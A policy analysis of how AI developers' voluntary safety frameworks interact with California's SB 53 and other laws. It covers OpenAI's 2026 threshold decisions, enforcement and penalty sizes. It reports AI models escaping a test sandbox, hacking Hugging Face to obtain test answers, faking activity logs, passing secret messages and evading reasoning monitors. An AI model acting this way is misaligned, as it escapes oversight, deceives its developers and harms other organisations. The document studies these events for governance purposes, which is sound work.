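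| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework, since May 2026 | Separate texts, with a reference to the voluntary one for more detail |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | Unclear | Unclear |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Unclear | Unclear |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework (older than OpenAI's document of the same name) | Unclear | Unclear |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Unclear | Unclear |

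Some of these companies may not have needed a statutory framework when the law took effect. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October 2025 that, by outside estimates, only a few models had passed 10^26 operations, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. It expected other major developers to follow soon.

### How each arrangement affects later edits

Suppose Larkfield AI, the fictional company from earlier sections, promises in its voluntary policy to give outside testers thirty days with each dangerous model. It wants to cut that to five. Its duties in California depend on how the policy relates to its legally binding document.

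| Arrangement | Effect of changing the voluntary policy |
|---|---|
| One document serves as both | The legal promise changes too, and Larkfield must publish and justify the change |
| The legal text is separate and omits the promise | The rules on frameworks require nothing |
| The legal text is separate and repeats the promise | Larkfield still owes thirty days until it edits the legal text as well |
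| The legal text adopts the voluntary policy "as amended from time to time" | The same as with one document |
| The legal text adopts a dated version of the policy | Larkfield still owes thirty days until it edits the legal text as well |

The effect of adopting the policy by reference, as in the last two rows, therefore depends on which version the legal text adopts. If it adopts whatever the policy currently says, loosening the policy also loosens the legal text. If it adopts the version of 1 January, the company is still bound by that version after it rewrites its policy. But the company can still edit the legal text, so fixing the version only ensures that it has to loosen the commitment in a document that the law covers.

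Anthropic and OpenAI appear to be in the second row for their promises to halt or delay development. OpenAI comes closest to adoption by reference. Its legal document refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for "additional detail" on how the company governs deployment, but such a reference doesn't normally make the additional detail binding.

The Attorney General could argue that the voluntary policy is also legally binding. SB 53 defines a framework by its function, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and a voluntary policy often fits that description. If that argument succeeded, a company couldn't keep its real safety rules outside the law by giving another document the official title. The companies would answer that SB 53 requires "a" framework, that they have said which document it is, and, in Anthropic's case, that the voluntary policy uses a different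 definition of catastrophic risk.

A court would probably accept the company's choice of document if that document adequately covered all ten required topics. If it covered one of them only by referring to the voluntary policy, the Attorney General would have a much stronger case that the policy, or at least the relevant part, belonged to the legal framework. Internal governance is one of the ten topics, so OpenAI's reference to the appendix may support such a case. But the legal document also has its own short section on governance, which may be enough to cover the topic.

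### Does separation defeat the purpose of the law?

In December 2025 Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would prevent companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as models improved or competition grew. Two months later it abandoned its best-known commitment openly, though probably not because of SB 53. A critic could conclude that the law binds companies only to promises they expected to be easy to keep.

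How damaging this is depends partly on SB 53's purpose. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk practices while giving government the means to verify their claims, in order to gather evidence for later policy. If that's the aim, a company's freedom to choose its binding promises is part of the design. The law can still produce useful evidence about risks when a company leaves its promise to pause out of the binding document, but officials checking that document can learn little about whether the company would keep the promise.

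Companies' separate, legally binding documents also cover some risks that the companies have dropped from their voluntary policies. Anthropic still lists radiological and nuclear threats as risks its compliance framework covers. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025 but included harmful manipulation in its legal document a year later. That document also uses SB 53's thresholds for severe harm, which are much lower than those in OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework.

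The coverage is sometimes shallow. For manipulation, OpenAI has no tiers in the published document, calls its approach exploratory, and says monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. The legal document also covers fewer models than the Preparedness Framework, because it applies only to models above the legal compute thresholds and the framework doesn't depend on those thresholds. If OpenAI found a way to train a dangerous model with much less computing power, only the voluntary policy might apply.

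The law can also apply to voluntary promises. SB 53 bans developers from making misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, wherever those statements appear. Suppose Larkfield's website promises thirty days of outside testing for models that could help build a biological weapon, and Larkfield releases one on day twelve of testing without changing the page. Larkfield may have misled the public even if its legal framework never mentioned the testing. Consumer protection law may also apply if customers relied on the promise.

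This ban helps against secret breaches but not much against open edits, because a promise that a company made sincerely and later withdrew in public was not false at the time. Anthropic's revision of February 2026 would be very hard to attack as deceptive, since the company had always reserved the right to change the policy and said clearly what it was changing. The ban may also miss statements about AI research thresholds, since it too depends on SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

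The companies' best argument for keeping separate documents is that the laws differ from one another and from the companies' own views of what is dangerous. California and the EU use different compute thresholds and lists of risks, and the EU requires a confidential framework that may contain details a company can't safely publish. In a single document, Anthropic would have had to combine its concern with human extinction and SB 53's figure of 50 deaths in one definition, or use two definitions throughout. A company that revises its voluntary policy as often as Anthropic does would also have to check every edit against several laws.

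That justifies writing a compliance document, but not leaving a promise to halt out of it. OpenAI already covers California and the EU in one public text and marks the passages that apply only to the EU. It could add the Critical halt to that text in a paragraph. SB 53 allows a framework to promise more than the law requires. A company that made such a promise would have to follow it, and would have to explain publicly if it later withdrew it.

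## What happened in 2026 when models reached the thresholds?

In 2026 OpenAI's models reached both cybersecurity thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, High and Critical. In February, when OpenAI released the first model it treated as High, it interpreted a disputed rule in the way that allowed the release. In July two of its models broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI rated neither as Critical. In August it applied the Critical threshold fairly strictly to its next model, Astra, and delayed parts of the work. It released Astra 27 days after first raising the alarm. The law played little visible part in any of these decisions.

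### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains why the company treated it as High. OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, running an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up or stay hidden. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first OpenAI model to pass its tests for all three. In the test of complete attacks, it succeeded at least once in 12 of 15 scenarios, up from 8 for its predecessor.

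OpenAI stressed that these results couldn't prove High ability. The simulated networks lacked the defences and monitoring of a hardened target, and the model solved nothing in a harder benchmark run by Irregular, a security lab. OpenAI rated the model High because it couldn't rule out that level of ability. That was the cautious choice, since a company trying to get around its framework could have used the same doubts to justify a lower rating.

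When a model is rated High for cyber ability, OpenAI requires, among other things, "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" before large-scale use inside the company. These protect against a model that deceives its developer or acts against instructions. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had gone ahead without them and so had broken SB 53, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026).

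OpenAI argued that the rule didn't apply, rather than claiming to have the safeguards in place. It acknowledged in the system card that its monitoring of internal use could not prevent harm in the way that a formal report on such safeguards would have to show. In the same document, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that the rule's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability.

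#### Was the wording ambiguous?

OpenAI's framework uses the phrase "in conjunction with" in the column that describes the risk, which explains that a model with strong cyber skills and long-range autonomy might get past the company's monitoring. The next column lists the safeguards OpenAI requires and does not include that condition. The risk description could limit the rule to models with both abilities, or it could be background to a rule that applies to every High model.

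OpenAI's reading gets some support from a table of abilities it was still researching. For long-range autonomy, the table lists the response as requiring a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High or Critical in any category. If OpenAI meant this response for models that had already shown autonomy, its condition was there from the start.

However, the framework lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the arguments that OpenAI may use to show that it has dealt with a misaligned model. A claim that a model lacks autonomy therefore belongs in the safeguards report, which the Safety Advisory Group then reviews, and isn't a reason to skip the report. This makes the critics' reading better than OpenAI's, though OpenAI's is not absurd.

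OpenAI also had little evidence on autonomy. It admitted that it had no robust tests or thresholds for it and relied on rough substitutes. The Midas Project pointed out that a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI had assumed that the model had High cyber ability because it couldn't rule this out, but it assumed that the model lacked autonomy even though it couldn't measure autonomy well. Assuming otherwise would have required safeguards that OpenAI didn't have.

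Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should in any case have clarified the rule before the release. The timing matters because a company that clarifies a rule well in advance can't be sure which reading will suit it. OpenAI published its clarification on the day it released the model.

OpenAI told Nolan that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. A case would first have had to establish which document was OpenAI's statutory framework in February, because the company identified its current one only in May. If it was the Preparedness Framework, a court could decide what the text required regardless of what OpenAI had meant. If the note changed the rule, OpenAI arguably had until 7 March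 to publish a modified framework and its reasons, but in the note it promised only to make the meaning more explicit in future versions.

### Did the models that attacked Hugging Face reach Critical?

In July two OpenAI models broke out of a locked-down test environment, the company disclosed. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had just released, and the other was a stronger model that it had not yet released. They used a zero-day exploit to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to find information about a cybersecurity test they were taking. Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* (2026) reports that Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, and Calvin both said this looked like Critical ability.

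A model can reach Critical by finding and building zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems. On the public evidence, the July models probably didn't meet that description, because they attacked only OpenAI's own environment and one other company. Johnston himself noted that "all severity levels" might require an exploit that gives deep control of a computer's operating system.

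But a model also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal. The incident fits this description much better. Meeting either description is enough, so Johnston's doubt about severity doesn't affect this one. The models worked on their own over a weekend, tried different ways in and chained several exploits together. OpenAI could still have argued that the targets weren't "hardened" or that the strategy wasn't "novel", since the framework doesn't define either word. The first argument would have been awkward, because OpenAI had built one of the targets to contain its own models.

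OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating. It said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. On 7 August OpenAI said it had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, but it did not name the unreleased model. In September it called Astra, which had no part in the attack, the first model it was designating as Critical, so it had not given the unreleased model that rating by then.

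High may have been the right rating for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI later built a set of 22 challenges around software like that in its internal systems, and Sol solved one while Astra solved ten, which suggests a real gap between them. But the challenges didn't test the unreleased model, which was the stronger of the two attackers. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the incident didn't cross the threshold, OpenAI needed to say much more about how the threshold works. That's a fair demand, because outsiders can hardly hold the company to a threshold they can't apply even to a well-publicised attack.

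#### What the framework required in July

A Critical rating would have triggered OpenAI's promise to halt further development. Even without the rating, OpenAI had promised extra safeguards during development for any model it forecast would reach Critical. After the attack, OpenAI would have found it hard to forecast that its next models would stay below Critical.

A High rating required both security controls during development and the misalignment safeguards at issue in February. Johnston pointed out that OpenAI could no longer rely on its February defence, since models that operate alone for days plainly have some long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were.

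OpenAI might have replied that the rule didn't apply, because it covers "large-scale internal deployment" and these models were taking a test. That would have exposed a gap in the framework, since the accident happened during an evaluation. OpenAI explained in August that its monitoring had a similar focus, on internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, which it considered riskiest. It had not monitored every run in which a model used tools.

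Whatever the rating, OpenAI did stop some work. It immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. These pauses covered part of what a Critical rating would have required. Unlike a halt under the framework, which ends only when the company has specified a standard, a voluntary pause can end whenever the company chooses.

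### Astra and the promise to halt

OpenAI evaluated Astra in early August and couldn't rule out that the model had Critical cyber ability. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described the slowdown that followed as possibly the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
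| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical, and paused Astra work that didn't meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Reported the two-week training pause, said its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold, and promised to "evolve" the framework |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run that it had paused |
| 1 September | Rated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
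| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

#### A strict reading of the threshold

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) supports the rating with evidence from tests on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a general goal and no hints. It took control of the computer after 29 hours through a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and after another 12 hours through the official release. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's access to full control within 12 hours.

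Irregular's results were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it did not successfully attack any fully hardened target and solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI could have cited those results to keep Astra below Critical, or argued that a browser and an operating system are not "many" systems, but it did neither. This is good evidence against the worry that a developer will always classify a model downwards when a threshold becomes burdensome.

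It is not conclusive, though. A lower rating would have been hard to defend in public so soon after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI also moved from "cannot rule out" to a firm rating in the same announcement that declared its safeguards sufficient (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026), so the firm rating never blocked a release for lack of safeguards.

#### Did OpenAI halt development?

OpenAI halted part of Astra's development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework required the slowdown, but the framework's wording is "halt further development", which most readers would have expected to cover all of it. On 7 August, OpenAI paused only the Astra activities that fell short of its new controls. By 18 August, some training and evaluation of Astra met the new rules, while a significant number of other workloads remained paused.

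In February, OpenAI gave a model a High rating because it could not rule out that the model had reached that threshold. Its statutory framework cites this practice as an example of its safety margins. OpenAI's defense would therefore be weak if it said that the halt applies to a model that has reached Critical, and that in August it had only failed to rule this out.

OpenAI has a better answer in the word "specified". Under the framework, the halt lasts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, not until it has installed them all or let anyone else check them. Its announcement of 7 August listed new controls, including isolated test environments, encryption of the model's weights and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent. If that list met a Critical standard, the halt could have begun and ended on the same day, and any work that followed the list could continue.

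On this reading, the promise to halt is a duty to write a standard and then meet it. That is a much weaker commitment than it sounds, but it can still be demanding. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who should pause the work unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The April 2025 framework contained nothing this specific.

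It is hard to determine how much of the slowdown the threshold caused, because OpenAI gave both Astra and the Hugging Face attack as reasons. The two-week pause in training followed the attack. Because of the finding about Astra, OpenAI had to monitor all of the model's use with tools, not only training and evaluations as it had planned. Astra's rating also put its workloads under the strictest security rules. Without the attack, the same threshold might have produced a shorter delay.

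#### The decision to release

To release a Critical model, OpenAI must judge that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It made Astra harder to trick into giving forbidden cyber help. In tests of such tricks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also restricted the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first and planned to give vetted defenders access later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that OpenAI acknowledged this would block some legitimate security work.

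Another safeguard is a system that monitors Astra's written reasoning and actions and can stop a task that looks unauthorised. But OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when told to carry out sabotage. The system also can't automatically pause tasks for users who reach the model through some technical interfaces.

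OpenAI answered that Astra is less inclined to misbehave. The company built tests from the hardest tasks in the evaluation its agents were taking when they attacked Hugging Face. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did. On 9 September, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that an absence of failures in such tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

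Outsiders can't tell whether all this meets such a vague standard, because the full safeguards report is internal. OpenAI wrote the Critical standard in August and decided in September that it had met that standard, when its leadership approved the release on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation.

#### The rewrite

OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, but apparently didn't. The definition of Critical in Astra's system card matches the 2025 text almost word for word, so OpenAI probably released the model under the old version, 16 days after promising to change it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the rewrite was under way and that most of the old document dated from 2023.

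OpenAI said it needed a broader approach that covered training as well as release and better suited the abilities of future models. It is unclear whether OpenAI has finished the new text. The High and Critical levels remained in place until at least 17 November, when OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) listed separate evaluations for each.

Company practice has meanwhile become stricter. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published a day later, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. The company now believes the responsible way to train frontier models is without live internet access, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It also requires safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

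These rules address the weaknesses exposed in July far better than the 2025 framework did. But OpenAI could replace its promise to halt with staged reviews like these and, with some justification, call the change an improvement. Although the reviews might make its everyday work safer, the change would remove the explicit instruction to stop. Calvin relied on that instruction in July when he asked whether OpenAI would have Critical safeguards before going further.

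### A similar incident at Anthropic

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, Axios reported. The incident put much less pressure on Anthropic's voluntary policy, which had no cyber threshold and dealt with misaligned AI mainly through reports and public goals.

OpenAI therefore had to answer for a specific promise to halt, while Anthropic had made no comparable promise about hacking. If the developer with the more specific framework faces harder questions after similar accidents, other developers have a reason to write less specific ones.

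### Loosening, tightening and the role of the law

The table classifies each decision by the routes to a looser framework described earlier. A decision counts as tighter if it left OpenAI with more protection than the text or its earlier practice required.

| Decision | Route | Effect | Visible role of the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards | Reinterpretation, or a plain breach if the critics are right | Looser | The Midas Project alleged a violation of SB 53 |
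| Not rating the unreleased July model as Critical | Possibly classification below the threshold | Unclear | None in the rating itself |
| Rating Astra as Critical | None, since OpenAI resolved the doubts upwards | Tighter | None |
| Pausing only part of the work on Astra | Reinterpretation of "halt" | Looser than the plain words, tighter than earlier practice | None |
| New monitoring, isolation and reviews | None | Tighter | None in the August announcements |
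| Rewriting the framework | Editing the text | Depends on the new text | A changed Critical definition would probably also require a change to the legal document |

OpenAI's looser decisions were about what its existing rules required, while the tighter ones mostly added measures that no written rule required. By the end of the year, OpenAI probably had much better protection against a dangerous cyber model than in January, but outsiders had less reason to expect it to interpret its own rules against its interests.

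OpenAI's announcements of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September present its decisions as applications of its own framework and don't mention SB 53 or the EU Code. The law may still have influenced the decisions, since OpenAI knew that California would require it to publish a report on Astra. Officials became more visibly involved after the decisions. The European Commission asked about the escapes in October, and California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in November, the Los Angeles Times reported.

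In February Nolan described OpenAI's safety commitments as legally binding in California, but in July Nolan described the Preparedness Framework as a voluntary commitment. Between the two disputes, OpenAI had named its Frontier Governance Framework as its statutory framework in California. That document contains neither the rule on misalignment safeguards that critics invoked in February nor the explicit halt that Calvin invoked in July, so critics could no longer turn either complaint into a simple allegation that OpenAI had broken its statutory framework.

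The legal text does make a quiet rewrite harder in one way, because its highest cyber tier repeats the Preparedness Framework's definition of Critical. If OpenAI raises the threshold in the framework, it must either change the legal document too or work with two conflicting definitions. OpenAI has promised to consult a board committee on any material change to the legal document and to publish its justification within 30 days.

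## Who checks compliance, and are the penalties large enough to change a decision?

In California, no official routinely checks whether a developer follows its safety framework, and the largest fine for breaking one is too small to make a developer delay a valuable release. The European Commission can demand evidence and can fine a large company more than it would gain by releasing early, but it has not yet fined anyone under its new powers. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 under older laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance.

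### How a breach could come to light

Suppose that Larkfield AI, the fictional company from earlier sections, promises in its statutory framework to give outside testers thirty days with any dangerous model. It releases one on day twelve and leaves the promise on its website. This plainly breaches SB 53, since Larkfield hasn't edited or reinterpreted the promise, but someone still has to notice the breach before the law can be enforced.

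If Larkfield's transparency report on the model mentions that outside testers had twelve days, anyone who has read the framework can spot the problem. In February, the Midas Project was able to accuse OpenAI of a violation partly because OpenAI had acknowledged the limits of its monitoring in its system card, and critics would have had less evidence against a less candid company.

Larkfield could also black out the dates. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of the law, under which a developer may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. An investigator could therefore ask for that version later, but would only do so after becoming suspicious.

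Developers must also report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but these reports are about accidents, so they wouldn't cover releasing a model eighteen days early. The reports and the summaries of internal risks that the office receives are exempt from California's public records law, so journalists and watchdog groups can't request them.

Outside investigators can learn much more if the company lets them in. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI gave access to METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that OpenAI limited them to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The two groups also agreed not to investigate how effective OpenAI's safeguards had been or how well it had responded. An enforcer would have needed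 to know both to determine whether OpenAI had followed its framework.

An attorney general can demand the answers with a subpoena, but the company may resist. California Attorney General Rob Bonta served one on OpenAI in September. In its later complaint, the state called the response "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and some redacted messages, according to a CyberScoop report quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. SB 53 has no separate penalty for inadequate answers to an investigator, whereas the European Commission can fine a developer for incomplete or misleading answers to its formal requests.

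### Can whistleblowers replace auditors?

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law contains no systematic way to verify compliance. The group expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions, and therefore to reach only fairly egregious cases. SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits. Illinois will require them from 2028.

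Defenders of SB 53 can reply that a company's employees are there every day, while an auditor visits once a year. The act prohibits a developer from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a problem to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate it. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk or that it has violated the act. A developer that breaks its own framework violates the act, so a Larkfield employee who reported the missing eighteen days would not have to show that the model was dangerous.

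The protection is fairly strong for those it covers. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The company may also have to pay the employee's legal fees. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

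But the act's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who sees the testing schedule must rely on California's general whistleblower law instead. The outside testers would know best that they had been given twelve days, but they are not Larkfield's employees. The act also does not list journalists or groups such as METR among those to whom an employee may safely report. New York's law is weaker still. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that the final version leaves out whistleblower protections.

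*Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025) traces part of the support for California's provisions on employees' legal right to report to a May 2024 controversy over OpenAI pressing departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company. In November 2026 the state accused OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). No court has ruled on that accusation, but if it is true, the legal right to report has not been enough to make employees comfortable using it.

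Liability for false statements also closes part of the gap. Larkfield must publish the steps it took to fulfil its framework, so it can't keep quiet about its testing. If it leaves the testing out, its report may not comply with the act. If it falsely claims thirty days, it commits a second violation, and anyone at Larkfield who knows the real dates could expose the lie.

The reply to Americans for Responsible Innovation is therefore convincing for deliberate breaches that many employees know about, but much less so for disputes about judgement. When OpenAI decided in February that its rule on misalignment safeguards didn't apply to GPT-5.3-Codex, it published its reasoning, and employees who agreed with it had nothing to report. The ban on false statements wouldn't have helped much either, because it exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. An auditor could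 have challenged OpenAI's reading of the rule before the release.

Enforcement also depends on state staff who can understand the evidence. In 2025 Bonta announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). The Carnegie Endowment's report *Trust but Verify*, which is broadly sympathetic to SB 53, concludes that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reports.

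### Why the July attack didn't require a report

At the same hearing, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. This surprised people who had assumed that the law was meant for exactly this kind of case, in which AI agents broke out of a test and hacked another company. The reason is the law's four-part definition of a critical safety incident.

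| Kind of critical safety incident | Did the July attack fit? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury | No, since nobody reported any injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Apparently not, since the act reserves that term for risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
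| Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody reported any injury |
| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Possibly |

Under the first three, a developer has to report only after serious harm. The legislature chose this partly on purpose, since a California State Assembly bill analysis lists an amendment that narrowed certain incident categories to those that actually result in harm. California therefore learns about near misses only if a company volunteers them, although they are probably the best warning of a worse accident.

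The state's conclusion looks less certain for the fourth kind. METR found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs and left each other secret messages, which sounds like deceiving the developer. The exclusion covers only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", and the attack happened during one designed to measure hacking skill. The hardest question is whether the deception showed materially increased catastrophic risk. One could argue that it did, because a model that can hack a company and hide the evidence could do the same to a hospital, or that stealing answers to a test is too far from killing 50 people to show such a risk.

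Snow spoke before METR published its findings in late August, so the office may not have known about the faked logs. After publication, a spokesperson defended the office's position, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it doesn't settle whether this incident was reportable.

In August OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the act. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another company's security and compromise its confidential information. The July attack would fit that description.

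None of this decides whether OpenAI followed its framework. The reporting duty depends on how much harm an incident did or how much risk it revealed, while the duty to follow a framework depends on whether the company did what it wrote. Larkfield could break the law by releasing a model on day twelve even if it harmed no one, and it could follow its whole framework and still have a disaster that it must report within 15 days. Snow's statement was about reporting, and it left the Attorney General free to compare OpenAI's conduct in July with the framework it had published in May. That framework had to cover risks from internal use, including models that get around oversight, so the comparison would not have been far-fetched.

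### How large are the fines?

SB 53 penalises a large developer for not publishing or sending a compliant document, making a banned false or misleading statement, not reporting an incident, or not complying with its own framework. The penalty for each violation depends on its severity and can't exceed $1 million. Only the Attorney General can sue for it.

New York's maximum penalty will be the same for a first violation and higher for later ones. Morrison Foerster reports that the final amendments cut the maximum for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later ones from $30 million to $3 million. A column in the New York Law Journal (2025) called these penalties "modest". Private citizens can't sue under the act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

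Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so if the developer broke the Act intentionally or negligently, refused a request for information or access, or ignored a requested measure such as a recall. To fine a developer for departing from its safety framework, the Commission would have to show that the departure also broke a duty in the Act, such as the duty to reduce systemic risks.

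Now suppose that Larkfield has revenue of $50 billion a year, or about $95,000 a minute.

| Law | Maximum | Time Larkfield needs to take in that much revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | About 10 minutes |
| New York, first violation | $1 million | About 10 minutes |
| New York, later violations | $3 million | About half an hour |
| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover, here $1.5 billion | About 11 days |

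The state fines are less trivial for a smaller company. A developer just over the $500 million revenue threshold would need more than 17 hours to take in $1 million. But a fixed maximum deters the richest companies least, and they are the most likely to train the most dangerous models.

### Would a fine change the release date?

A company that cares only about money will compare what it would gain from breaking a rule with the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it. Suppose that releasing the model a month earlier brings Larkfield an extra $250 million in sales, which is 6% of its normal monthly revenue. After the cost of running the model, it keeps $100 million. These figures are invented but plausible for a company of this size with a popular new model.

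| Chance that Larkfield pays the maximum | Expected fine, California | Expected fine, New York (later violation) | Expected fine, EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10,000 | $30,000 | $15 million |
| 10% | $100,000 | $300,000 | $150 million |
| 50% | $500,000 | $1.5 million | $750 million |
| 100% | $1 million | $3 million | $1.5 billion |

The state fines are too small to deter Larkfield, even with perfect detection. If it were certain to pay California's maximum, it would still be $99 million better off releasing early. If it had a 10% chance of paying, the fine would deter it only if the early release were worth less than $100,000, about one minute's revenue. New York's original maximum of $30 million wouldn't have been enough either.

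In the EU, Larkfield's decision depends heavily on how likely it thinks a fine is. It should wait if it sees more than about a 7% chance of paying the full $1.5 billion. However, the Commission must take proportionality into account and would probably not impose the maximum for eighteen missing days of testing. If Larkfield expected a fine of a tenth of the maximum, it would wait only if it saw more than a 67% chance of paying. No fines are on record so far, so a company has little basis for estimating either the chance of a fine or its size.

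This comparison assumes that Larkfield must either break its promise or wait. In California it can also edit its framework to cut testing from thirty days to twelve, as long as it publishes its reasons. This is so easy that even a $1 million fine may well make Larkfield prefer it to a secret breach. The model would still get only twelve days of testing. The edit would help Larkfield less under the EU Code, because the Code's own rules on outside testing would still apply.

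### What the sum leaves out

The most obvious omission is repeat violations. SB 53 sets a maximum penalty per violation but doesn't define how to count violations. If the Attorney General persuaded a court to treat each of the eighteen missing days as a violation, and added one for a false report, the maximum would rise to $19 million. Larkfield would still gain far more than it paid. To cancel the gain, the court would have to find a hundred violations and impose the maximum for every one. That might happen if a court counted a violation for each customer who used the model, but nothing in the act clearly supports counting that way.

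An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, could hurt a developer much more than a fine. If a judge made Larkfield withdraw the model for a month, it would lose about $100 million, a hundred times the maximum fine. SB 53 doesn't expressly let the Attorney General seek an injunction against a developer that violates its framework. But it leaves other legal remedies intact, and California's Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" business practices. Courts have long let the state use that law against violations of other statutes, so it could probably seek an injunction for a breach of SB 53.

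Damage to its reputation could also deter Larkfield from breaking a safety promise. On the same assumptions about costs, it would lose its $100 million gain if a public finding that it had broken one reduced its sales by $250 million, or 0.5% of a year's revenue. Hospitals, banks and governments that buy AI might react at least that strongly, and so might researchers choosing where to work. But customers may not care about a missed testing period if the model works well and nothing goes wrong. They also react only to breaches they hear about, so this penalty depends on detection too.

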